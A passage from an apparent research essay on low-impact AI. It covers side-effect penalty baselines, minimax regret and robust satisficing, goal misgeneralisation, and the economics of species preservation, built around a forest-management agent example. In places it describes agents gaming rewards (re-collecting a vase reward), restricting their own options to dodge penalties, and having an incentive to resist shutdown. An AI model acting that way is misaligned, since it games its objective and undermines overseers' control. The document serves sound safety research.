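3. If it walks on to the shop, the vase also breaks. That is no different from doing nothing, so the agent pays nothing more.
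4. If it shuts the door first, the vase survives, but the agent doesn't get back what it paid in step 1. It also reaches the shop later, and if gains count, it pays again for saving the vase.

The agent therefore leaves the door open. With the inaction baseline, it would compare the result with a world where it had stayed at home and the vase was intact, so it would have a reason to shut the door.

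Krakovna has also described a version with a car. The car has to accelerate to set off along a straight road, and then keeps moving at a constant speed if it does nothing. A pedestrian is crossing the road at a red light ahead. As soon as the car accelerates, the rollout applies the penalty for hitting the pedestrian. Once the car is moving, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome, so driving through the light adds no further penalty, while braking probably does. With the inaction baseline, the car would never have set off and the pedestrian would be unharmed, so the car has a reason to stop and then accelerate again.

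Shutting the door, braking at the light and putting the vase back on the belt all undo an effect of the agent's own actions. The inaction baseline gives the agent an incentive to do all three, and the stepwise baseline removes it. Designers therefore face a trade-off between penalizing delayed effects and avoiding offsetting. Whether an effect should be undone depends on the purpose of the task. The agent should shut the door, since opening it was only a means of getting to the shop, but it should not put the vase back on the belt, since the task was to save the vase.

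In the AXRP interview, Krakovna said she no longer thought the stepwise baseline was a good idea. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses it because it penalizes each action only once and never penalizes inaction.

### Rewarding a task that stays done

Krakovna and colleagues suggest returning to the inaction baseline and using the task reward to prevent bad offsetting. The agent would get a reward of 1 in every state where the vase is intact, rather than a single reward for taking it off the belt, so it would lose reward by putting the vase back. With the single reward, in the first version of the test, the agent kept moving the vase on and off the belt to collect the reward again.

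Lindner and colleagues have three objections:

- A state in which the task is done can still include harmful side effects. If the reward for staying in that state is large enough to stop the agent from undoing its success, it may also be large enough to make the agent ignore the harm.
- Many tasks have no finished state. A chemical plant, for example, may earn reward for every tonne it produces.
- An agent that keeps earning reward after finishing its task has a reason to stop people from switching it off.

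Krakovna conceded in the interview that designers may find it hard to write such a reward. If an AI system discovers a cure for cancer, the people it saves will go on to do things that nobody could list in advance. Under the inaction baseline, all of these count as departures from the default. Krakovna mentioned resetting the baseline once the task is complete, but called this "a bit hacky" and said she didn't know what the right baseline was.

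Lindner and colleagues propose using a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which. The agent would leave alone the effects of reaching its goal, such as the vase's survival, but could undo the other effects of its actions. This requires a reliable graph and a task with a definite goal.

Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, consider a compromise in which the agent plans a short series of actions and compares the whole series with doing nothing over the same period. The agent then has a reason to shut a door it opened during the series, but not to reverse things it did years ago. Reversing old changes can do harm because people have made decisions that depend on them. If a forestry agency built a road ten years ago and a village has grown up beside it, removing the road wouldn't reduce the agency's impact. But the penalty still misses harm that appears after the period ends.

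### Giving up abilities to avoid a penalty

In 2020 Armstrong argued that the stepwise baseline also makes an agent *dynamically inconsistent*, meaning that it would give up reward to restrict its own later choices. In his example, a robot earns a reward for reaching a blue button, and its only auxiliary goal is to reach a red one. The short route to the blue button passes close to the red one. Approaching the red button makes it easier to reach, and moving away makes it harder, so the robot incurs a penalty both times.

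If the robot temporarily disables its ability to move south, it can no longer reach the red button quickly from anywhere on the route. It incurs one penalty for this loss, then takes the short route without further penalty. The robot was never going to move south, so the restriction changes only what it could have done.

The forest agent could do the same. Suppose it has to drive its felling machines through the forest to mend a road on the far side. While the machines are among the trees, the agent could clear the land immediately, so its attainable biomass value rises from 9 to 10, then falls back to 9 as they leave. If biomass is the only auxiliary goal and all changes count, the trip has a penalty of 2. But if the agent first locks the saws so that it can't clear the forest for two years, its attainable value falls to 8.1, a penalty of 0.9, and the trip adds nothing. The agent has reduced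 its penalty by giving up an option, which the penalty was meant to discourage.

Armstrong later traced the problem to how the penalty measures ability. Attainable value is calculated as the best the agent could do with all its available actions, so the agent can change it by removing some of those actions. This can also happen with the other two baselines.

### When doing nothing is unsafe or undefined

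Doing nothing is usually safe for a cleaning robot, but it leads to a crash for an agent driving a car on a winding road. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a stepwise baseline then gives the agent no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Rollouts have a similar flaw because they assume the agent stops acting after its next action. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that can consider jumping but can't include its landing in the prediction.

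The inaction baseline has the same problem if the agent takes over a car that is already moving. Here it matters whether "inaction" means that the agent is present but passive or that it was never there. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, use the second definition. They imagine sending the AI's activation signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it, and their baseline is the world in which the signal is blocked. In that world, a person would presumably still be driving the car.

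Designers could also choose an active default, such as following the road, but they would need a new one for each kind of task. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a related proposal by Kosoy, in which the reference is an agent that always hands the decision to a person. That proposal sets a standard for judging an agent's performance, whereas an impact baseline is only a reference point for measuring change.

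Krakovna noted in the interview that outside a gridworld, it is often unclear what doing nothing would mean. One answer is to define it in a contract. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a paper on pricing the risks of agents' actions, lets the contract specify both the no-op and the parts of the world that count, such as financial ledgers, databases and legal commitments. This removes the ambiguity for the agent, but the people who write the contract still have to choose a default.

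### When every action looks large

In a chaotic system, such as the weather, a tiny disturbance can eventually make a large difference. If an agent compares the exact world after its action with the exact world after doing nothing, even taking a step can seem to have an enormous impact. Lindner and colleagues warn that the agent will then either do nothing or, if its designers weaken the penalty enough to let it move, do real damage. Better predictions make this worse, because the agent can foresee more of the differences.

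Armstrong and Levinstein's example is an AI that makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter on the day of a very close election. The voter eats apricots instead of biscuits and, partly for that reason, votes for a different candidate, who wins. They think this should count as a low impact because nobody could have predicted it. They therefore compare probabilities instead of exact outcomes. Designers would choose millions or billions of varied facts about the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. If *V* is a complete set of values for these facts, and *X* means that the AI was switched on, one possible penalty is

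R = max |P(*V* | *X*) − P(*V* | not *X*)|,

where the maximum is over all possible sets of values. The breakfast hardly changes these probabilities, but taking over the world would change a great many.

Krakovna and colleagues have a reason to avoid averages like these. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a person will walk into a room and knock over a vase. The agent shouldn't stop the person if they come in, and it shouldn't break the vase if they don't. But an agent that kept the person out and then broke the vase itself one time in ten would leave the probability of a broken vase unchanged. To rule this out, the agent has to compare the result of its action with what would have happened on that particular occasion if it hadn't acted. A simulator can replay the same random events without the agent's action, but nobody knows how to do this outside a simulation. Comparing individual occasions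 also brings back the problem of chaos.

### A fire in the forest

Suppose lightning starts a fire that will destroy the old forest unless the agent puts it out. The fire would lower the attainable biomass value from 9 to 4 and the attainable species value from 30 to 0 (on the scale that adds 30 to every species value). Weighted by credence, that is a change of 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 30 = 10. If all changes count and the agent has no other reward at stake, the baselines lead to these results:

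| Baseline | Lightning starts the fire | The ministry has made the agent put the fire out | A brush fire lit by the agent is about to spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Agent puts it out | Clearing has a penalty of 6.8 | Agent puts it out |
| Inaction | Agent lets it burn | Clearing reduces the penalty from 10 to 4.8 | Agent puts it out |
| Stepwise inaction, with rollouts | Agent lets it burn | Clearing has a penalty of 6.8 | Agent lets it spread |

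The middle entry is the most alarming. If the agent had never acted, the forest would have burned down, so under the inaction baseline the agent gets a penalty of 10 for saving it. Clearing the land brings the world closer to the burned one, which lowers its penalty. Counting only losses wouldn't help, because the species would have been lost in the fire anyway, so clearing would have no penalty at all.

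The starting-state agent seems to do best, but it would put out every natural fire, including any that the forest needs. Whether that is a fault depends on the interpretation of its goal and on its ontology. In the coarse model, burned land that should grow back is still forest, so even the starting-state agent ignores the fire. The fire is a large change in a model that records living wood, but it may be a small one in a model that records species, if the plants and animals are adapted to fire, because burning and regrowth help keep the community the same.

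The default can also change with the ontology. In the old model, the no-op was a single action called "keep the forest". Suppose the agency has in fact been sending crews to put out fires for fifty years. Once the new model includes fires and crews, doing nothing could mean letting the crews carry on or sending nobody. Letting them carry on fits the biomass interpretation, which values the standing wood, while sending nobody fits the species interpretation if the community depends on natural fires.

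The designers could give each interpretation its own default. Suppose the fire would do the species no harm, and putting it out would lower the attainable species value by 10 because some plants need fire to reproduce. Letting the forest burn loses 5 under the biomass interpretation, whose default is to send the crews, so the weighted penalty is 0.8 × 5 = 4. Putting out the fire loses 10 under the species interpretation, whose default is to send nobody, so the weighted penalty is 0.2 × 10 = 2. The agent should send the crews, but it would let the fire burn if its credence in the biomass interpretation were below two thirds. Both choices carry a penalty because the two interpretations define doing nothing differently.

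## Minimax regret and robust satisficing across interpretations

When the fire broke out, the right choice depended on whether the agent's credence in the biomass interpretation was above two thirds. An agent that doesn't trust its credences enough to decide this way may want a rule that relies on them less. *Minimax regret* doesn't use credences at all, while *robust satisficing* replaces the agent's single best guess with a range of possibilities.

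### Regret in the forest example

Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, defined the loss from an action as the gap between what a person gets and what they could have got by knowing the truth. Most writers now call this *regret*. Savage avoided the word because it sounds emotional and suggests that people always find out what they lost. If V(*a*, *i*) is the value of action *a* under interpretation *i*, then

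regret(*a*, *i*) = max V(*b*, *i*) − V(*a*, *i*),

where the maximum is over all available actions *b*. The agent finds the largest regret each action could have and chooses the action for which this is smallest. The rule comes from Abraham Wald, who worked among statisticians who thought it meaningless to give hypotheses probabilities.

| Action | Value if biomass is right | Value if species is right | Regret if biomass is right | Regret if species is right | Largest regret |
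|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and replant now | 10 | −30 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Keep the forest for good | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Wait a year, learn, then choose | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Waiting has by far the lowest maximum regret, because the agent loses at most 1, from clearing a year late. If the agent will learn nothing, waiting has no such advantage, and the agent keeps the forest permanently, even at a credence of 0.999 in the biomass interpretation, when clearing has an expected value of 9.96.

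Savage's version also lets people randomize their choice. Without the option of waiting, an agent that clears the forest with probability 1/4 has an expected regret of 7.5 under either interpretation, which is lower than the maximum regret of 10 from leaving the forest standing. Randomizing is an odd way to decide what happens to a country's last old forest, since the agent still has a one-in-four chance of losing 30. If values are proportional to area, clearing a quarter of the land gives the same figures without randomizing.

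The rule can also justify paying for evidence. In one of Savage's examples, a player has to guess whether the odd one out of three coins is a penny or a dime, and a wrong guess costs 8. Guessing at random has an expected loss of 4. For a fee of 1, the player can look at one coin chosen at random and guess that the odd one is the other kind, which is wrong a third of the time. The expected loss is then 1 + 8/3, or about 3.67, so the player should pay.

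The forest agent can do something similar with a report that is 80% accurate and arrives next year. If it clears the forest only when the report supports the biomass interpretation, its expected regret is 2.8 under that interpretation and 5.4 under the species interpretation. This is still better than keeping the forest permanently.

### Comparing units

Minimax regret avoids part of the problem of comparing interpretations. Adding 100 to every value in the species column leaves all the regrets unchanged, because the best value in the column also rises by 100. The same addition can change the choice under the cruder *maximin* rule, which picks the action with the best worst value. With the original figures and no option of waiting, a maximin agent keeps the forest, because the worst value is 0 for keeping and −30 for clearing. After the addition, clearing is worth 10 or 70 and keeping is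 worth 0 or 100, so the agent clears the forest.

But the agent still needs a common unit. If it divides the species values by ten and can't wait, the largest regret is 3 for clearing the forest and 10 for keeping it, so the agent clears it, even though nothing about the forest or the evidence has changed. The option to wait makes the choice less sensitive to scale, since waiting has a largest regret of 1 and remains best until the species loss falls below 1.

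The same difficulty may affect a climate study that applied the rule to a dispute about values. *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad, 2022) treats both the right climate model and the right discount rate for harm to later generations as uncertain. It considers a range of discount rates and finds that minimax regret leads to a fairly low one, 2% a year. Distant damage counts for more at low rates, so the largest regrets may occur there and determine the result. *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (2026) notes that the model was relatively simple and that the costs of damage and of cutting emissions are also uncertain.

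Because minimax regret ignores credences, splitting the biomass interpretation into ten similar versions doesn't change the agent's choice, but adding one extreme interpretation can. If someone adds an interpretation under which leaving the trees standing for another year loses 100 and clearing them loses nothing, the agent will clear the forest, however far-fetched that interpretation is. Savage called the rule "flagrantly undemocratic" when a group uses it, because an opinion has the same influence however many people hold it. In practice, he expected users to leave out opinions that their colleagues would find absurd, which is a judgement of probability.

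### How unused options change the choice

An option the agent would never choose can still affect which option it chooses. Suppose thinning the forest is worth +5 under the biomass interpretation and −6 under the species interpretation, and the agent cannot wait.

| Action | Largest regret if clearing is impossible | Largest regret if clearing is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the forest | 5 | 10 |
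| Thin | 6 | 6 |
| Clear and replant | – | 30 |

The agent keeps the forest if clearing is impossible and thins it otherwise. A timber company could therefore get the forest thinned by offering a contract to clear it, knowing that the agency would refuse.

Herman Chernoff objected that, under minimax regret, adding an option can change the choice among the existing ones. Savage compared this to a shopper who switches from chicken to duck on hearing that the butcher also has goose. He accepted that the rule can't be a way of finding the best action and defended it only as a rule of thumb. But the switch would be less strange in a committee that had been about to settle on chicken and then compromised on duck, and an agent with several interpretations is somewhat like that committee. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, uses this dependence on other options to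 identify when a person perceives a situation as ambiguous.

The dependence causes more trouble when the agent chooses repeatedly. Suppose thinning can't start until next year, by which time the permit to clear will have expired. While clearing is still possible, the agent plans to thin, but next year it will prefer to keep the forest unless it still compares its remaining options with clearing. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (Halpern and Leung, 2015) shows that including such forgone opportunities can make a big difference to behaviour, and gives conditions under which an agent that includes them will later choose as it planned.

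### Planning with an uncertain reward function

Researchers have used minimax regret to plan for people who can't state exactly what they want. In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier (2012) assume that a program is given a model of how its actions affect the world, but only upper and lower bounds on each reward. A policy's maximum regret is the most it could fall short of the best policy under any reward function within the bounds. The program looks for the policy that makes this shortfall smallest. If the policy's maximum regret is δ, no other policy can do better by more than δ, whichever of these reward functions is right.

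To find the policy, the program first picks one that does well under a few reward functions. It then searches for the reward function under which that policy has the most regret and adds it to the list. It repeats these steps until the search finds no reward function that gives the policy more regret than those already on the list.

The program can then reduce the regret by asking yes-or-no questions, such as whether a reward is at least 5. It asks about rewards that are very uncertain and that its own policy or the adversary's would often collect. On 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, it needed fewer than 100 questions on average to find a policy that was certain to be optimal. By then it had removed only about a third of the original uncertainty. In a problem about sharing computing resources between two servers, it asked about 12% of the 900 combinations of state and action,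 compared with 68% when it used a maximin policy to choose its questions.

The forest agent could save effort in the same way. If it can't wait, it only has to ask whether the species loss is more than 10, because the difference between 30 and 40 doesn't matter. However, the method assumes that the bounds contain the true reward function, and exact calculation was feasible only for small problems.

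*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) applies minimax regret to side effects. Its agent divides the features of its world into those it may change, those it must not change and those it isn't sure it may change. It leaves the uncertain ones alone until the user gives permission. In one example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest route would dirty a carpet, and other routes involve moving a box or opening a door.

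The robot first works out which permissions could affect its plans, so it never needs to ask about a box that no good route would disturb. If it can ask only one question, about a limited number of features, it picks the one with the smallest worst-case regret, meaning the furthest that question could fall short of the best alternative. In 1,500 simulated trials with ten carpets, this method matched an exhaustive search and took less time. A simpler method that added features greedily did well when the robot could ask about only a few carpets, but fell behind as that number grew.

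The robot uses regret here only to choose what to ask. A poor question can't make it less safe, because its safety comes from the ban on changing unknown features. That ban protects only features in the robot's ontology. The robot may also have no safe route at all. For that case, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, aim to find a safe policy, or prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible.

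### Training on cases where two goals differ

Minimax regret can also help during training, when two goals usually call for the same behaviour. In *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent remains capable in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a simulated mouse that has to find cheese in a maze. If the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner, the mouse may learn to go to the corner rather than to the cheese.

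They prove two results about training that finds a policy within a small margin ε of optimal. If total rewards are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a mouse trained to maximise average reward can ignore the cheese and still be within the margin, provided that at most a share ε of the mazes have cheese elsewhere. But a mouse whose largest regret across the mazes is within ε of the smallest achievable will also be within ε of the best possible result on any mixture of the mazes.

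In their experiments, an adversary picked mazes where the mouse seemed to have high regret, and the mouse trained on those. They compared this with ordinary training on random mazes in three environments. In the corner task, ordinary training failed unless about 10% of the mazes had the cheese outside the corner, while all the adversarial methods succeeded with only 1%. The most flexible adversary, when it could calculate regret exactly, produced the right behaviour in all three environments even when only one maze in 100,000 distinguished the goals.

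Regret is hard to estimate. In a more complex task with keys and chests, the same adversary did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate the best possible score from the mouse's past attempts. The mouse rarely scored well in the mazes that mattered, so the adversary underestimated the regret there.

The proof assumes that training reliably rewards the true goal in the unusual mazes, so the forest agent can't rely on it. The mouse can also see where the cheese is, so one policy can have zero regret in every maze. The forest agent can't tell which interpretation is right, and none of its actions has zero regret under both. Its designers could still use an adversary to find cases where wood and species conflict, but someone would have to decide what the agent should do in them.

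### Settling for a good enough result

To *satisfice* is to accept a result that is good enough. *What Makes A Good Decision?* recommends the option that produces a good enough outcome under the widest set of circumstances (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011). The agent therefore has to decide what counts as good enough and what range of circumstances to consider.

In Yakov Ben-Haim's *info-gap theory*, the range grows outwards from a best estimate. An action's robustness is the largest distance *h* such that the action reaches the acceptable level for every possibility within *h* of the estimate. Suppose the forest agent estimates its credence in biomass at 0.8 and accepts any expected value of at least 0. Clearing is acceptable down to a credence of 0.75, so its robustness is 0.05. Thinning, with its original values of +5 and −5, is acceptable down to 0.5, so its robustness is 0.3. This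 comparison is less useful if the agent has no idea whether 0.8 is roughly right.

*Robust decision making*, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, uses computer simulations to explore many possible futures. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad 2022) describes a study of whether governments should combine carbon taxes with subsidies for energy-saving technology. The researchers selected 1,611 plausible combinations of economic and climate assumptions, identified the five assumptions that mattered most, and measured each policy's regret as these varied. The combined policy could do better than a tax alone if people's preferences differed and either the technology had increasing returns to scale or people learned about it by using it. Researchers finish such a study by searching for futures in which the favoured policy fails.

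For the forest agent, the range could be all credences in the biomass interpretation from 0.4 to 1. The table gives the share of this range in which each action's expected value reaches the acceptable level.

| Acceptable level | Clear now | Thin | Keep for good | Wait and learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42% | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 33% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | 17% | 0% | 93% |
| 9.5 | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

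If the agent can't wait, it should keep the forest when its target is 0, thin it when the target is 2 and clear it when the target is 4. If it can wait and learn, waiting is at least as good as any other option until the target reaches about 8.7. Above that, only clearing has much chance of meeting the target, so an agent with an ambitious enough target will clear the forest, even though this is an irreversible gamble.

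The agent can also set a separate minimum level for each interpretation, in that interpretation's own units. For example, it might require at least as much wood as today and no lost species. It then doesn't need an exchange rate between wood and species, because rescaling either column rescales its level too. Keeping the forest and waiting both meet these requirements. But if the agent requires a gain of 9.5 in wood and no lost species, every action in the table fails at least one requirement, and the agent has to decide which requirement matters more.

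### Mogensen and Thorstad's assessment

The argument for robustness is that the best policy under a person's best-guess probabilities can be disastrous under other probabilities the evidence doesn't rule out. Mogensen and Thorstad find this appealing but raise two difficulties.

Robust satisficing may bring credences back in. To say that an action succeeds in 42% of a range, the agent has to measure the range. If it treats this measure as a probability, it can average over the range to get a single credence, which is 0.7 for the forest agent. It could then maximise expected value instead.

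Mogensen and Thorstad suggest in reply that the probabilities in the range may not be rival candidates for one correct answer. If the evidence is vague, the right response may be a vague state of belief, represented by the whole range. Measuring parts of the range is then not the same as assigning them probabilities. They aren't sure this will persuade people. The reply fails when the agent counts possible states of the world, because exactly one of those is true, and it fails for interpretations too if exactly one of them is right. It is stronger if no fact settles what the instruction meant.

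The other difficulty is explaining why an agent should look for an action that is good enough in most cases rather than one that is best in most cases. Their answer compares the possible probabilities to voters. Choosing the action that is most often best is like an election in which each voter has one vote, so similar candidates can split the vote. If the forest agent can only clear or keep the forest, keeping is best in 58% of the range. Suppose the agent distinguishes two nearly identical ways of keeping it, each slightly better in half of those cases. Each is then best in 29% of the range, and clearing wins with 42%. Robust satisficing is like *approval voting*, in which voters can support every candidate they find acceptable, so the same voters can support both ways of keeping the forest.

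This argument works only if the acceptable level is fixed. Lempert and colleagues usually define a good enough result as one with little regret, so adding an option can change which results are acceptable. They prefer regret because decision-makers don't want to look foolish beside the alternatives they rejected. Mogensen and Thorstad think avoiding split votes matters much more. They add that if nobody could have prevented a runaway greenhouse effect, no choice would involve regret, but it would still be a catastrophe.

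Approval voting may not be better than every other voting method, so they don't treat the argument as settled. They also suggest using robust satisficing only to narrow the choice, because an agent that accepted any good-enough action could pick one that is worse than another in every case. Their assessment covers uncertainty about facts but not disagreement about values. Lempert and colleagues want strategies that perform well under different measures of value, which is closer to the forest agent's problem.

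### When the rules favour waiting

Both rules favour a reversible action only when it limits the losses they measure. Suppose that waiting to learn which interpretation is right loses *d* in value under the biomass interpretation and nothing under the species interpretation. Under minimax regret, waiting is better than clearing as long as *d* is below 30. With a credence of 0.8 in biomass, an agent that maximises expected value and includes option value should wait only if 0.8 × *d* is less than 0.2 × 30, so *d* must be below 7.5.

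The table compares the rules when the agent can clear now, keep the forest for good, or wait. The satisficing agent uses the range from 0.4 to 1 and a level of 2.

| Situation | Expected value with option value | Minimax regret | Robust satisficing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth arrives in one year | Wait | Wait | Wait |
| Truth arrives in 20 years | Clear | Wait | Clear |
| Truth arrives in one year, species loss is 3 | Clear | Wait | Clear or wait |

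In the second situation, waiting has an expected value of about 1, compared with 2 for clearing, but its largest regret is 8.8, less than the 10 from keeping the forest permanently. The minimax-regret agent would wait even a thousand years to learn the right interpretation, since the regret from waiting never quite reaches 10. A satisficing agent with a level of 0 would also leave the trees standing, because it has no reason to seek more than 0.

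Minimax regret can also make an agent act hastily. Suppose an infestation will spread to neighbouring forests unless the agent clears the land this year. Waiting is then worth −25 under the biomass interpretation and still 0 under the species interpretation. The largest regret from waiting is 35, compared with 30 from clearing, so the agent clears the forest at once. It does so even if its credence in the biomass interpretation is only 0.1, which gives clearing an expected value of −26 and waiting −2.5. A satisficing agent that considered credences from 0 to 0.2 and accepted any option with an expected value of at least −5 across that range would wait.

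The safe minimum standard, a rule for protecting endangered species, limits this kind of problem by allowing an exception when protection would cost too much.

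## Preserving species whose future value is unknown

The economist S. V. Ciriacy-Wantrup developed the safe minimum standard in the late 1940s and early 1950s for resources that people can destroy but not restore. A species is the usual example. It enters what he called the *critical zone* when it has so few members or so little habitat left that it may not survive. The standard is to keep the species out of that zone.

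Governments that protect species face a real-world version of the forest agent's problem, because they don't know what a species will be worth or what people will value it for. Bishop (1977), in *The Economics of Endangered Species*, gives the example of the bison. The Plains Indians built an economy on it, using it for food, clothing and shelter. A century later, people valued it instead for its place in history and as breeding stock for beef cattle.

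People also know little about nature itself. Some American states paid bounties for killing horseshoe crabs, which medical researchers later used to detect bacterial toxins. By 1977, researchers had screened only about 2% of flowering plants for alkaloids, the group of compounds that includes morphine and quinine.

### Preserve unless the cost is unacceptable

*Endangered Species and Uncertainty* (Bishop, 1978) gave the rule its best-known form, which is to avoid extinction unless the social costs are unacceptably large. The game-theoretic defence came from Ciriacy-Wantrup, who had compared conservation to a game against nature in which the player doesn't know the probabilities and tries to minimise the largest possible loss.

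Bishop had already seen two problems with this defence. If the worst loss from an extinction were $300 million, a society playing the game would spend $299,999,999 to prevent it, however unlikely the loss was. The player must also know every possible outcome and what it is worth, which nobody knows about a species. Bishop preferred to compare the standard to fire insurance, which people buy only when it is cheap.

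The California condor shows how the rule works. About 50 birds were left in 1977. Their last major nesting area also looked promising for oil and gas, but exploration there would almost certainly have caused their irreversible extinction. Leaving the land undeveloped would keep the oil available for later, and Bishop estimated that it would cost about $3 million a year, or around 1% of what Americans spent on chewing gum. This estimate was probably too high, because he assumed that the price of oil would stay constant while the oil remained in the ground.

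John Krutilla and Anthony Fisher reached a similar rule through ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They first ask whether the benefits of development would exceed its costs even if it did no environmental damage, and often they would not. If they would, Krutilla and Fisher subtract the benefits of preservation that economists can measure, such as recreation. If the result still favors development, they give preservation the benefit of the doubt, because the calculation leaves out quasi-option value and *existence value*, which is what people would pay just to know that a species such as the blue whale survives. They also expected natural places to become more valuable relative to raw materials, because technology can provide substitutes for oil but not for the sight of a condor.

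Neither rule specifies how large a cost is unacceptable. Bishop thought society had to decide this as a question of fairness between generations, and that economists should only calculate the price of preservation. Bishop and Scott, in *The Safe Minimum Standard of Conservation and Environmental Economics*, suggest looking to the law of trusts. American courts expect trustees to put preserving other people's property first and to take fewer risks with it than a business owner would take with their own. This principle favors caution but doesn't set a limit on cost. Alan Randall and Michael Farmer thought that a threat to a species should trigger a "serious and searching decision process" before anyone relaxed the standard. Their approach makes the standard mainly a requirement to justify relaxing it, rather than a rule for deciding whether to preserve a species.

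### The trouble with the game

Bishop later withdrew the game-theoretic defence. In *Endangered species and the safe minimum standard*, he and Ready showed that two equally plausible games give opposite answers. They concluded that game theory can't justify the standard, though they still found the standard intuitively appealing.

Suppose that in two games, preserving a species costs 100, and the species turns out either to matter a great deal or not at all. In the first game, losing a species that matters causes a disaster that costs 300. In the second, preserving one that matters leads to a cure worth 300.

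| Game | Action | If the species matters | If it doesn't | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster | Preserve | −100 | −100 | −100 | 100 |
| Disaster | Let it die out | −300 | 0 | −300 | 200 |
| Cure | Preserve | 200 | −100 | −100 | 100 |
| Cure | Let it die out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 |

A player who considers only the worst possible result preserves the species in the first game and lets it die out in the second. Yet in both games, preserving the species is 200 better than letting it die out if the species matters, and 100 worse if it doesn't. The games differ only in whether the world without the species counts as a disaster or as normal life.

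Palmini (1999), in *Uncertainty, risk aversion, and the game theoretic foundations of the safe minimum standard*, replied that game theory can justify the standard after all. Under minimax regret, for example, the right choice in both games is to preserve the species as long as the cost is below 150, half of what is at stake. This rules out spending $299,999,999 to prevent a loss of $300 million. But applying minimax regret still requires a figure for the largest possible loss.

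Bishop and Scott think nobody has such a figure. They argue that people usually make decisions about species without knowing all the possible outcomes, let alone their probabilities, a state they call *nescience*. One of their examples shows why assigning equal probabilities doesn't help. A dam will cool a river, and a rare fish will die out if the water gets too cold to spawn in, unless the dam also creates new spawning grounds downstream. Extinction has a probability of one half if the possible outcomes are extinction and survival, but one third if survival in the old spawning grounds and survival in the new ones count separately. The forest agent had the same difficulty when its designers split one interpretation into ten.

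Bishop and Scott recommend the standard under nescience as a rule of thumb for people with limited knowledge. They admit that they have described the problem rather than solved it, and that a rule dominated by the worst outcome imaginable would not be a good basis for decisions either.

### What one more species is worth

Bishop and Scott discuss David Simpson and Amy Craft's 1996 estimates of what species are worth as sources of new drugs. Under assumptions many people would consider generous, Simpson and Craft valued one additional species at about $33,000. They put the loss of a quarter of the world's species at $111 billion, or about 0.01% of the world's projected output.

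The value of one more species is low because other species can take its place. Suppose a drug is worth $1 billion, each of 10,000 species has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing it, and each test costs $900,000. A company tests one species after another until it finds the drug. An extra species matters only if all the others fail. The probability of that is about 1 in 22,000, so the extra species adds less than $5 to the company's expected profit. If there were only 1,000 other species, it would add about $37,000.

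Advance information can change this. Suppose people living near the forest use one plant as a medicine, and this raises its chance of containing the drug to 1 in 20. The company would test that plant first. A success would save the company a search that takes about a thousand tests on average, so the plant is worth about $44 million, even with 10,000 other species to fall back on. This is one reason researchers spend long hours asking local people about plants. But such information raises the value only of species that somebody already has reason to suspect, which would have excluded the mould that led to penicillin.

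Bishop and Scott accept that the low estimates cast doubt on the fear of large losses, but give several reasons not to rely on them. The estimates cover only drugs, and leave out crops, fuels and the support that living things give to soil and water. They also assume that drugs can easily replace one another. Simpson and Craft had noted that aspirin helps with some symptoms of AIDS, but few patients would consider it an adequate substitute for a more effective drug. In a later paper, Craft and Simpson compared the model behind these estimates with one that doesn't assume easy substitution, and concluded that the estimated value of a species depends on the model and the figures used.

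A loss that is a tiny share of world output can also be a disaster for the people it affects. At the 3% discount rate used in the estimates, a dollar lost in a hundred years counts as five cents today, which assumes a view of what is fair between generations.

Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, obtained a much larger figure for a single plant. A search of a remote mountain range in the Mexican state of Jalisco had found a wild relative of corn that grows back every year and resists several major corn viruses. In a partly hypothetical calculation, they estimated the value of keeping the land undeveloped while research continued. They assumed that preservation had a one in four chance of producing any benefit, with a best case of $6.82 billion from cheaper corn.

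The expected future benefit was only $0.763 billion for preservation, compared with $3.111 billion for development, but the quasi-option value was still $0.328 billion. An agency should therefore develop the land immediately only if the first-period benefits of development exceed those of preservation by more than $0.328 billion.

This is about 10,000 times the estimate for one additional species in drug research. The two figures are compatible because the first concerns a known relative of a major crop and the second a species about which nobody knows anything. Fisher and Hanemann admit to "cheating", because the plant had already been found, and suggest reading their figure as the value in the year before its discovery. The same reasoning makes the loss of 30 in the forest example hard to defend if every species in the old forest also lives in a hundred other forests.

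### Choosing between species

A conservation agency with a limited budget can't save every species, and Martin Weitzman proposed his "Noah's Ark" ranking in 1998 to address this problem. Suppose a million dollars would either raise a beetle's chance of survival from 50% to 90% or raise an orchid's from 50% to 60%. If the agency's goal is to save as many species as possible, it should help the beetle, because the money would save 0.4 species on average, compared with 0.1 if spent on the orchid.

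The agency may choose differently if it counts the traits that would be lost with each species. Suppose each species has 20 traits that might prove useful. The beetle shares all but 2 of its traits with a close relative that is in no danger, while 10 of the orchid's traits exist nowhere else. Helping the beetle saves 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 traits on average, and helping the orchid saves 0.1 × 10 = 1. The agency should therefore help the orchid, even though the money raises its chance of survival by much less.

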